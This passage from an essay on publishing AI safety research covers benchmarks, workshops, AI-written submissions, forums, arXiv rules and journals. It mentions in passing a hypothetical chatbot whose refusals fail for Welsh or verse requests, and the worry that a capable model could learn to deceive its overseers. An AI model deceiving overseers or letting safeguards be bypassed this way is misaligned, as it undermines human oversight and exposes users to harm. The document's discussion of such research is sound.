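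Many outsiders judge interpretability by its usefulness instead. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. *Is interpretability for control or for science* describes a 2025 ICML workshop panel where someone asked how to interest researchers who often see little use in the field. Holding interpretability to a natural-science standard does not answer these critics, who may accept that a circuit is real but not see how to use it.

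*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is meant to show whether new methods are real improvements. It covers four tasks and five models. One track compares methods for finding the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular quantity or concept. Researchers can develop their methods on public data but must upload their results for scoring on a private test set. In one of the four tasks, for which the designers generated 40,000 examples, the model has to complete a sentence by choosing between two names, such as Mary and John.

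The benchmark addresses a real weakness, because without shared tests researchers can pick the behaviour and model that best suit their own method. A common test also makes disappointing results easier to see, such as the finding that sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons at locating concepts, which agrees with Google DeepMind's negative result. But nobody knows the complete correct circuit for a real language model, so the benchmark has to score circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. The simplified GPT-2 circuit did very well on a similar measure even though it was missing known parts.

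The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues also helps only some authors with reviewers. Researchers with a new method for finding circuits can now report a record score on several models, but someone who spends months explaining one behaviour in one model still has no score to report. The task that Wang and colleagues set out to explain has become a convenient test for other people's methods. In May 2026, seven years after the release of GPT-2 small, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* called the task a "tractable benchmark" and used it partly because success is easy to score.

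### When only one model matters

A finding can be important for safety even if it applies to only one model. Suppose the student from the earlier examples studies a chatbot with 100 million users and discovers that its refusals depend on a component that responds only to English, so dangerous requests in Welsh get through. If no other chatbot has this flaw, researchers learn little from the finding about language models in general, but the company needs to know about it immediately.

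On the AXRP podcast, Nanda gave a similar reason for his research. He expected it to be hard to tell whether a very capable system behaves well because it has the right goals or because it has learned to deceive. He therefore thought that being able to examine one specific system mattered more for reducing catastrophic risk than solving general puzzles about deep learning. He described the core of the field as understanding a single trained model, even if that takes a lot of time and effort.

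Reviewers of such a paper should ask for a different kind of generality. The student would have to show that the flaw appears in the version people use and across the many ways they phrase requests, for which fifteen sentence templates would not be enough. The explanation would also have to be more complete than the one for GPT-2 small. If the company removed a component that caused harmful answers, other parts of the model might take over its function, as Rushing and Nanda observed with ordinary heads. The company would then have to test the repaired model again instead of relying on the circuit diagram.

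Findings about a single model go out of date quickly because companies replace their models often. Nanda thought that a method that took two years to check one system for bad intentions would be reasonably useful, and that one that took a day would be much more useful. A two-year check might finish after the company had withdrawn the model. A method fast enough to use before release would have to work on models its inventors had never seen, so reviewers would be right to ask for results on more than one model.

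## Safety workshops in place of the main track

Workshops are one-day events attached to a conference, each with its own organizers, topic and reviewers. Researchers often use them to present early results, or results that main-track reviewers might call too narrow, such as an analysis of a single model. Safety researchers have run workshops at the big machine learning conferences since at least 2016.

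### What a workshop offers

Suppose the student who found that a chatbot answers dangerous requests written in verse has tried only 40 requests and cannot yet explain the result. That is too little for a nine-page NeurIPS paper but enough for a typical short workshop paper of four pages.

The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in Vienna in July 2024, alongside ICML. According to its website (ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024), authors could submit papers of four or eight pages. The organizers wanted new techniques, as well as qualitative studies of a network's parts, rigorous negative results, software, tutorials, position pieces and clearer explanations of badly explained ideas. Several of these would have had no obvious place in ICML's main track.

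Workshop reviewers still judged originality, technical strength and relevance, much as conference reviewers do. The bigger difference is probably who the reviewers are. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked anyone who had written a paper in the field to help review submissions. These reviewers know how long it takes to analyse a single model and may be slower to demand several more. They may also share authors' assumptions that an outsider would question.

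Workshops also review papers quickly. For the 2026 edition, submissions were due on 8 May and decisions on 12 June, five weeks later. NeurIPS, whose deadline was two days earlier, took twenty weeks to reach decisions.

Most of these workshops are non-archival, so authors can still submit the same paper to a conference. SafeAI, a workshop at the general AI conference AAAI, is one exception. It put its 2022 papers in an archival series, and nobody can remove a paper from it. A student who published there would have to check whether a later venue would still consider the work.

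### From reliability to existential risk

In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and five colleagues organized the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML in New York. Two of the six worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, but the call for papers contained little hint of such dangers. In *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people can be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, a question that could interest any engineer, whatever they thought about superintelligence. His examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

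A second edition followed at NeurIPS that December, with support from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, it had 29 papers, and such workshops help by embedding safety in the wider field and providing a publication venue. ICML hosted another edition in 2017, and its description in ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* again included self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

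The organizers of SafeML, at ICLR in 2019, tried more openly to bring together people who worked on present-day faults and people who worried about advanced future systems. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted about 100 attendees and sorted the 35 accepted papers by topic:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
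| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system) dominated the programme because they made up half the submissions on near-term safety. They were also a popular subject at the time, with established numerical tests, so this workshop partly reproduced the main track's preferences. Ian Goodfellow, an invited speaker, urged the audience to look beyond the small alterations that most of this work allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same point two years later.

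The five long-term papers were more varied. One described an incentive that could lead a household robot to wake its owner early, because it is easier to predict whether somebody wants coffee if they are already awake. Another, by Clark and Hadfield, proposed that AI companies should have to buy regulatory services from private firms, which the government would oversee. Such a proposal could now go to a position paper track, but in 2019 a workshop was one of the few places to present it at a machine learning conference.

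By 2022 organizers no longer had to present their concerns as reliability engineering. The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, the official description by Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, uses the more cautious phrase "long-term and long-tail safety risks". The workshop covered the four areas from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Its submission total doesn't seem to be public, so it's hard to say whether the prize money attracted many new people.

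The organizers were experienced. Steinhardt had started the 2016 series, and Victoria Krakovna had helped run SafeML. A few committed people account for much of this history, and a series can end when they move on. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety now lists the 2022 workshop as a past project. The center's *CAIS Field Building* lists a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks as an active project.

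More recent workshops tend to cover a single part of safety. ICML's 2026 programme included workshops on mechanistic interpretability, technical AI governance and pluralistic alignment, which is about systems that serve people with different values. Only two of its 44 workshop titles contain the word "safety", and both also mention agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### Competition to host a workshop

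Workshops are more welcoming than the main track once they exist, but the conferences turn down most proposals for them.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 17.8% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22.5% |

The figures come from NeurIPS (2022), *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026), and NeurIPS (2026). The NeurIPS total for 2026 excludes 23 invalid proposals. At ICML in 2026, workshop proposals were less likely to be accepted than papers, which had a 26.6% acceptance rate. Organizers of average strength who sent a proposal to both ICML and NeurIPS that year had about a 36% chance of at least one acceptance, if the two decisions were independent.

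Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, ICML's two workshop chairs, selected the workshops without outside reviewers. One of them read each proposal and removed any with a weakness such as unconfirmed speakers or vague roles for the organizers. About 70 were left, and the chairs thought all of them would have made great workshops. To narrow these to 44, they compared proposals on similar topics and discussed them in video calls. They admit that some of these decisions reflected their "personal taste as scientists". For returning workshops, they also had to decide whether to invite the same group again or give a new one a chance.

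NeurIPS used 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each workshop proposal. They considered the workshop's likely impact and originality, and the quality of its organizers and speakers. Judging organizers and speakers probably favors people who are already well known. NeurIPS also barred anyone from being an organizer on more than two proposals, which limits how many workshops a small group of safety researchers can propose.

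None of this depends on benchmark scores. A topic that reviewers find hard to score can still make a good workshop, and both conferences wanted a varied programme. Fashion still matters, because popular topics attract more proposals. More than 60 of ICML's proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful. A proposal on the safety of agents therefore had many rivals, while one on an obscure problem might have had none, though the chairs still had to believe that enough people would come.

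### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in numbers

The best figures for any safety workshop come from the program chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports submissions for all three editions: 143 for ICML 2024, 320 for NeurIPS 2025 and 801 for ICML 2026. The last two editions were only seven months apart. If submissions doubled twice more, the workshop would have about 3,200, roughly as many as ICLR received for 2022.

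Two acceptance rates have circulated for the 2026 edition, about 25% and about 44%. By the chairs' account, they differ because the higher one includes virtual posters. ICML gave the workshop room for roughly 200 posters, which is 25% of the 801 submissions. The area chairs judged more papers than this good enough, and the chairs accepted the surplus as virtual posters instead of rejecting it for lack of space. A rate of 44% corresponds to about 350 papers, so roughly 150 would have been virtual posters. The higher rate is the better measure of how many papers met the workshop's standard, and the lower rate is the chance that a submission got a place in Seoul.

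Both rates are well below that of the first edition, which accepted 93 of 143 papers, or 65%. In 2026 the acceptance rate for a place in the room was about the same as for ICML's main track, but this doesn't mean the two were equally hard to get into, because different people submit and a four-page paper takes less work.

Growth on this scale also strains peer review. NeurIPS (2022) asked workshop organizers to plan for three reviews per paper and no more than three papers per reviewer. By that standard, the 742 papers sent out for review in 2026 would have needed at least 742 reviewers, in a field that had held its first workshop only two years earlier. The organizers would have had trouble finding that many specialists, so sympathetic reviewers who know the methods may be getting rarer at this workshop.

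### Papers and reviews written by AI

Arditi and colleagues began their analysis because many submissions made no sense to them. Although they are specialists in the field, they sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Before review, they automatically checked for abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and for references to papers that do not exist. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions at this stage, all for an incomprehensible abstract or blatantly invented references.

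The chairs also ran the full text of all papers and reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that divides a text into chunks and estimates the probability that each is AI-written. They flagged every chunk with a probability above 0.75 and scored each paper by its share of flagged chunks.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Submissions with a single author | 9% | 24% |
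| Submissions whose first author led at least one other | 6% | 19% |
| Reviews with at least one flagged chunk | Almost none | 50% |
| Reviews flagged throughout | Almost none | 17% |

Single-author papers rose from about 13 to about 190 over the two years, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the workshop's growth. One person was first author of six submissions in 2026. Both single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors were more AI-generated than average. This fits the suspicion that some people now have an AI agent run experiments and write them up with little supervision. But it may also be that independent researchers rely on AI for the writing because they have no colleagues to edit their English.

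Pangram's program cannot tell these apart because it measures the style of the text, not who did the research. Outright mistakes about style are probably a smaller problem. In the company's own test on reviews from 2022, the program never mistook a fully human review for a fully AI-generated one. The company also gave the chairs free use of the program.

The spotlight papers were still mostly human-written, and more than 90% of them had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. The rejected papers were the most heavily AI-generated. This is partly circular for the 59 early rejections, since a high score on the abstract was one of the two ways a paper could come under suspicion. But the pattern among the other papers suggests that human reviewers and area chairs could still recognize good work, or at least that they disliked the style of the AI-written papers.

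Heavily AI-generated papers scored higher on average in AI-written reviews (3.82) than in human-written ones (3.08). Part of that gap could exist because the two kinds of review covered different papers, so the chairs also looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both. On these, the AI-written review was on average 1.38 points higher. The sample is small, and reviewers who hand their work to an AI may be less demanding to begin with. But the result agrees with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which rewriting the abstract alone often raised an AI reviewer's rating.

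Main conferences have the same problem. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, slightly more than at the workshop. NeurIPS (2026) found that 273 of the 969 submissions to its position paper track (28.2%) had every chunk of text flagged as AI-generated. Workshops may still find the problem harder to handle, because they last a single day and their volunteer organisers have less time to build defences.

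### Whether workshops feed the main track

Some workshops openly take papers that the main conference has rejected. AISafety (2022), held at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, welcomed papers that the conference had not accepted and invited authors to include the reviews. The *Call for Papers* (2022) for a NeurIPS workshop allowed authors to submit a paper that was also under review for the main track, but required them to withdraw it from the workshop if NeurIPS accepted it. They also had to attach the NeurIPS reviews and a letter describing what they had improved since.

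The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, by contrast, has opened up to main-track papers. In 2024 its organizers refused papers that a conference had already accepted. Its 2026 announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited papers from ICML's main track, papers under review at NeurIPS and unpublished work. An author could finish a paper for the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May and send a version to the workshop two days later. That author would be using the workshop in addition to the main track, and might get comments from specialists months before NeurIPS decides.

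The timing of deadlines also makes workshops less useful as a fallback for rejected papers. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the submission date for its workshops, almost four weeks before its main-track decisions. An author who waited for a main-track rejection would have missed the deadline for any workshop that used the suggested date.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many safety workshop papers later reach a main track. A researcher could start by searching later proceedings for the 93 papers from 2024, allowing for changes of title, like that of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They would also have to exclude papers that were already under review at a conference when the workshop accepted them, because a later acceptance is weak evidence of whether the workshop helped. A paper that never appears again may have been rejected elsewhere, or its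 author may have been content with the four-page version and not submitted it again.

ICLR accepted the study of GPT-2 small and the one on modular addition for its 2023 conference, more than a year before the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. This timing suggests that interpretability researchers didn't start the workshop because the main track shut them out. The subject already had some standing, which may have helped the organizers get the workshop approved. Exclusion from the main track is a more plausible explanation for workshops on long-term safety. Only five of SafeML's 35 papers were on that subject, even though the workshop's organizers wanted such papers.

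### Credit and scrutiny

A workshop gives researchers an audience that understands their problem. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) reports that more than 600 people attended the 2025 edition. A doctoral student working alone on an unusual question about refusals could get advice there from people who have studied refusals for years, and might find a collaborator with access to other models. The student could hardly arrange that otherwise.

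Workshop papers earn less recognition than main-track papers, though the evidence for this is indirect. For ICML 2026, the Munich institute MCML (2026) listed its 72 main-track papers separately from its 16 workshop papers, and Mila (2026), an institute in Montreal, counted 82 main-conference papers but described its workshop papers only as "dozens more". Workshop papers seem to earn more recognition within the safety field. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, names a paper accepted at NeurIPS workshops among the notable outputs of its summer 2024 cohort, in the same sentence as one that won a best paper award at ICML. A student who hopes to work at a safety organization may therefore do well with a workshop paper, while one who wants a faculty post will probably also need a main-track version.

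The lower credit is reasonable given how lightly reviewers check the work. At the 2024 interpretability workshop, reviewers had less than four weeks, did not have to read the appendices, and accepted about two thirds of the papers. That review is enough to establish that the student's transcripts look genuine and the question is interesting. It would not be enough for a company deciding whether to rely on a new safeguard, or to justify citing a workshop paper as established fact.

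A virtual poster at a workshop brings the modest credit of an acceptance but not the in-person conversations that are, for many authors, the main reason to submit. As submissions outgrow the space for posters, more authors will have to present virtually.

Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after anonymous review. ICLR already does this. At most workshops, rejections stay private, so an author loses nothing by submitting six careless papers. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is trying a different remedy, an annual limit on submissions. According to a comment on the chairs' analysis, its single-author submissions had increased 13-fold in a year, and each author may now submit two papers alone, or more with co-authors.

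Publishing the names would probably discourage careless submissions, but it might also discourage the student, who has 40 requests in verse, no explanation, and good reason to avoid a public rejection early in a career. A quota would be easier on that student because it limits only people who submit many papers, but it wouldn't stop an author from submitting a single incoherent paper.

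## Safety research published without peer review

Many safety researchers publish work without peer review, mainly on discussion forums, AI companies' websites and arXiv. Some do this before submitting a paper to a conference, and others do it instead of submitting one. The student with 40 dangerous requests in verse, for example, could make the finding public without a workshop by posting the transcripts on a forum the same afternoon.

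### How each outlet checks the work

| Outlet | Who decides what appears | Who checks it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | The author, within the site's rules | Readers, through comments and votes |
| An AI company's website | The company, after colleagues have read the work | Outsiders, usually on other sites |
| arXiv | Volunteer moderators | Other researchers, in later papers |

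LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Posts on the Alignment Forum, which is restricted to approved members, also appear on LessWrong, where other users can comment. Votes affect how prominently the sites display a post, and a vote from a user with a high reputation score counts for more than a newcomer's. The total reflects what regular readers valued, which may differ from what is correct. A conference gives nearly every paper three or four reviews, whereas a widely read post can attract dozens of detailed comments and an obscure one may get none.

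One critic of the alignment forums complained that authors there gain status by coining terms, using impressive mathematics that yields no useful claim, and winning the approval of insiders. Lipton and Steinhardt found much the same faults in conference papers, but authors evidently develop them without conference review too.

AI companies publish research papers on their websites, along with system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests of its abilities and safety. Colleagues at the company can check this work thoroughly because they can read the code and question the authors for as long as they like. But they work for the company that sells the model, and the company decides what to leave out. It may invite outside testers and publish their findings, but it still controls their access. Readers of a system card are in much the same position as the auditors in Luo and colleagues'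 experiment who saw only a manuscript. Those auditors did much worse than the ones who had records of the work.

arXiv's moderators check whether a submission looks like research, fits a subject category and might interest specialists. They do not review it and give authors no feedback. Under *Policies for specific content types*, they typically turn away opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work, so the student's transcripts would need to become a proper paper first.

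Authors without a university affiliation may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. In *To publish or not to publish*, an independent writer on AI governance describes asking three authors for an endorsement and getting no replies. The writer needed publications to gain the credibility that publishing required.

### Distill's attempt to combine review and explanation

The journal *Distill* tried to give unconventional work the standing of a reviewed paper. Nielsen (2017) announced it as an interactive, visual journal for machine learning, whose articles would ideally combine explanation, code, data and diagrams that readers could manipulate. Its founders believed that good explanations were undervalued because institutions did not see them as real scientific publications. *Distill* therefore offered authors peer review, a listing in Google Scholar and a neutral place for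 people from several institutions to publish together. Vanschoren and Yeung later used similar reasoning when they offered dataset builders the chance to publish a paper at NeurIPS.

In July 2021 *Distill*'s editors stopped taking new papers for a year, and the break later became indefinite. Distill (2021) explained that they no longer believed a journal would get unconventional articles taken seriously. In their view, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones ignored unconventional articles even if a journal had reviewed them. The editors also concluded that authors lacked time and design skills more than they lacked a venue. NeurIPS's dataset track may have grown where *Distill* did not because people were already building datasets and could earn a NeurIPS paper for them, which employers recognized.

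The volunteer editors had also taken on conflicting jobs. They spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles and then had to accept or reject work they had helped to shape. If an editor contributed enough to become a co-author, the journal appeared to favor its own staff. It had already declined to publish several of the editors' own articles for this reason, even though the editors thought readers would have benefited. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became almost as slow as at an ordinary journal.

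Distill recommended self-publication for most papers. Authors who ask colleagues for comments have a strong reason to move quickly, and the colleagues can focus on helping because they don't have to decide whether to accept the paper. The editors doubted that conventional review was good at catching errors and preferred to focus review on important or controversial papers, because they had seen reviewers put far more effort into public discussions that mattered to the field. This approach works less well for students who have no colleagues to ask, or for catching errors in papers that nobody yet considers important.

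### Outside comments on Anthropic's research

Chris Olah, one of the four people who drafted that announcement, leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Since December 2021 his team has published much of its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where no independent editor decides what appears. The site continues the line of research that *Zoom In* introduced in *Distill*. Its articles are often far longer than a conference paper and include interactive diagrams.

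Some of the articles include signed comments from outside researchers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines how networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues invited comments on it from people with whom they had discussed early results. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety organization, reported replicating many of the experiments and finding that some results looked quite different with another activation function, the rule that turns an artificial neuron's input into its output. Conference reviewers rarely repeat experiments, and the signed comment lets readers see both the results and who obtained them.

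But Anthropic's researchers chose the commenters, who could not have stopped publication. People who have already discussed a project with the researchers are also less likely to question its basic assumptions. The team also publishes shorter updates on preliminary work and asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. People who cite an update may not pass that warning on.

### Whether to seek conference acceptance

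In 2023 David Krueger, a safety researcher in a university computer science department, criticized colleagues outside academia for not writing papers. His LessWrong post *Publish or perish* recounts several conversations with them in condensed form. They told him they could simply talk to the people they already worked with. Krueger replied that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. They then said they did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should require outputs that academics can easily understand and assess.

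Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects researchers from competition because newcomers have to come to them. Commenters objected that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, and that an idea on LessWrong is easier to steal because its author gets less academic credit. They thought people avoided academic writing because it was tedious or not worth the time. Krueger replied that he was describing the effects of incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

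Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, gave the most developed reply. He distinguished three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to other safety researchers, and explaining them to the wider machine learning field. He agreed that the last was worth some effort, but thought the safety community might already be doing too much of it. Safety researchers in computer science departments regularly write papers, and useful ideas can spread through them. Byrnes thought that for some projects, writing for a conference would halve the time left for the first two activities, and that the effect would be worse if it influenced the choice of topic. He compared safety researchers to climate modellers, who he thought should spend most of their time improving models with other specialists, in their own jargon.

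Byrnes also questioned whether conferences were a good way to reach outsiders. Few people read most conference papers closely, and a blog post without safety jargon might reach as many researchers in much less time. In his own field, he emailed questions to neuroscientists and asked for comments on drafts. After two years of full-time work, he was confident that many more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had put the same effort into journal papers.

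A researcher who wrote for both journals and forums replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive. Byrnes also had a doctorate, while many younger researchers had no record that would persuade a stranger to answer an email. The researcher argued that publication is a public good. The author bears the burden of publishing while other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He added that some forum work that felt like progress would not survive review because it repeated research its authors did not know about.

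Other commenters described how academics react to forum articles. One had shown some to people in machine learning, who did not recognize the authors and assumed that journals had good reasons for not publishing the articles. Some could not tell whether an article was wrong, because it was not tied closely enough to code or mathematics. A commenter in mainstream machine learning research found papers written to impress reviewers frustrating, but often found LessWrong posts even harder to understand. These anecdotes are some evidence against Byrnes's hope that good ideas will simply spread, because they suggest that outsiders can find forum posts hard to use even when the posts are free to read.

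In a discussion of Redwood Research's work, Nanda said he was not convinced that getting his modular addition paper into ICLR had been a good use of time. In his view, the biggest drawback was shaping a paper's results and story to suit reviewers, whose preferences he thought had little to do with what makes interpretability research good. This did limited damage to his own paper because he had finished the research before deciding to submit it, though he regretted that "progress measures" had ended up in the title. He thought it could be extremely harmful if researchers chose their projects with reviewers in mind. He had nothing against careful writing, and thought posting a preprint took little effort and was worthwhile.

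Nanda estimated that seriously pursuing publication takes more than 10 to 20% of a project's time. One of the critics he was answering accepted that estimate but thought most of the time was well spent, because it made the writing clearer and the evidence stronger. By the critic's estimate, no more than 5% was completely wasted, on tasks such as changing the page layout or running an experiment with a known result to satisfy a reviewer. Nanda himself had said that review greatly improved the modular addition paper.

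Suppose publishing takes a fifth of the time spent on each project. A researcher who skips it can complete five projects in the time of four, so publishing is worthwhile if it makes each project at least 25% more valuable, counting the benefits to other people. The student's finding about verse could easily gain that much, since any company that trains chatbots could use it. If publishing would halve a researcher's output, as Byrnes feared for some work, it would have to make each project twice as valuable. It is much less likely to do that for an early theoretical idea that only a few specialists can assess.

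People on both sides of the discussion recommended preprints as a compromise. Preprints are easy to cite, reach academics and do not have to satisfy reviewers, but they have since become harder to use for conceptual work.

### arXiv's rule on position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that it would consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). Acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it made the change because of a flood of papers that language models had made quick and easy to write, and described it as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Ordinary research papers do not need prior review, as The Decoder reported.

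arXiv gave no figures to support its reasoning. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods to estimate how many papers language models had written. The share was higher among review papers, but there were almost six times as many such papers among the non-reviews. Even if arXiv kept out every review article, roughly six in seven of the AI-written papers would remain. The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. The Computers and Society category, where some work on AI policy appears, could lose half its papers.

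arXiv's current rule, which requires a venue to accept a position paper before arXiv will post it, affects conceptual safety work more than experimental work. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* a position paper. ICML rejected it, so under this rule it would have stayed off arXiv until another venue accepted it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, apparently never formally published, might never have appeared on arXiv if moderators had classed it as a position paper. A paper that presents a threat model with a new experiment would probably count as research, so authors have another reason to add an experiment whether or not the argument needs it.

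Position papers can now reach arXiv through the position tracks at ICML and NeurIPS, but their authors have to wait months for a decision before posting. Experimental papers can gain readers and citations during that time. Stanford Libraries invited the university's authors to put affected papers in its own repository, which immediately gives each paper a permanent identifier. Independent researchers can't use that repository and will probably turn to a forum, where academics are less likely to see and test their arguments.

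arXiv does not appear to have relaxed the rule by early December 2026, and it has added other restrictions. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363.

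Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how quickly science enters the record, and points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. But the limit will hardly affect someone who writes one conceptual paper a year. It has not reduced the total number of submissions so far either. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September.

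### How errors come to light

The study of GPT-2 small was already available as a preprint when an ICLR reviewer objected to its measure of success and its use of averages. The objections did not overturn the main findings, but they showed that the evidence was weaker than the paper's wording suggested.

The closest comparable case on the forums is Turner's unqualified claim, from December 2019, that optimal policies tend to seek power. LessWrong's yearly reassessment of older posts led to a rewrite that publicly corrected the claim, but only after about a year. It is unclear whether a reader or Turner noticed the mistake.

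Two cases cannot show which system catches more errors. Formal review also misses some serious ones, as when ICLR's reviewers accepted the paper that introduced Adam even though it contained an incorrect proof. To compare the systems, specialists would have to check a random sample of forum posts, laboratory reports and conference papers with equal care. Nobody seems to have done this, so the number of unnoticed errors in unreviewed safety research is unknown. A reader who runs a safety programme, commenting on an article about the field's insularity in the AI newsletter *Transformer*, said that the community has a start-up mindset and spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. The founders of *An alignment journal* also see significant gaps in peer review for alignment research.

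Mistakes can also be harder to correct in work published outside the usual venues. arXiv accepts short comments on papers it hosts, but rarely on others. If the student found a mistake in an article that exists only on Anthropic's website, they would probably have to write a full paper to post the correction on arXiv. They could post it on LessWrong the same day, but Anthropic would decide whether to tell readers of the original article.

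## Venues that do not ask for better scores

Several venues do not require authors to beat an earlier score. They include *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), special tracks at the big conferences, and the Alignment Journal, which opened in 2026. TMLR, an online journal, accepts studies of whether earlier results hold up, so even a correction to an article on a company's website could go through peer review there. These venues differ a lot in what they look for instead of better scores, as TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, NeurIPS's position paper call (2026) and *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), and the Alignment Journal's scope show.

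| Venue | What a paper needs | What the venue turns away |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR | Claims that the evidence supports, and findings that some readers would want to know | Bold claims without evidence |
| NeurIPS position paper track | A clear, well-argued view on a question of current interest | Literature reviews, and papers that fit another track |
| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Acceptance by TMLR, with replication as the main subject | Replications of papers from before 2025 |
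| Alignment Journal | Correctness, insight into intelligent systems, and high value to some alignment researchers | Benchmarks, datasets, and interpretability findings without a formal claim |

### Claims and evidence at TMLR

TMLR's reviewers decide whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. They cannot reject a paper for falling short of the state of the art or for using a method that isn't novel enough. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should assume someone would.

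Authors whose evidence falls short can run more experiments or claim less. For example, the student whose second training scheme did about as well as Method A could claim that any improvement is probably smaller than 3.3 points. Reviewers would then have to decide whether anyone who works on refusals wants to know that. TMLR's example of a paper that fails this test is a class report that reruns a published experiment and teaches readers nothing more general.

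TMLR still recognizes importance through certifications, which are labels for papers it has already accepted. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a "Featured" paper is roughly equivalent to a conference spotlight. Some certifications also let authors present at a conference. The 64 TMLR papers that NeurIPS chose for its 2026 meeting include *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, on how researchers find circuits in networks, and *RPP*, on detecting poisoned training data. These papers went through a second selection, so they are not typical of the journal.

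The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) records 908 papers published that year, up from 550 in 2023, and about 150 submissions a month. That suggests TMLR accepts half of its submissions or a little more, about twice the rate of the big conferences. The higher rate may not mean that TMLR's standard is half as strict, because authors can submit when they are ready and revise their papers during review.

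The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, also emphasizes technical correctness. In October it began accepting papers all year, partly so that editors can pick reviewers for their expertise. When a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it often has to use whoever is available.

### Arguments at NeurIPS and ICML

Authors in the NeurIPS position track may support their view with reasoning, experiments or an analysis of the literature, and use methods from any discipline. They must be able to state the central claim in fewer than three sentences. NeurIPS (2026) suggests positions as technical as "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" and as broad as "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society".

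These criteria would have suited Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's paper on misaligned AI, which ICML rejected in 2023. Reviewers could still have objected to its claim that future systems will have far-reaching goals. NeurIPS requires authors to ground claims about machine learning systems in technical research and warns that an urgent topic does not excuse a weak argument.

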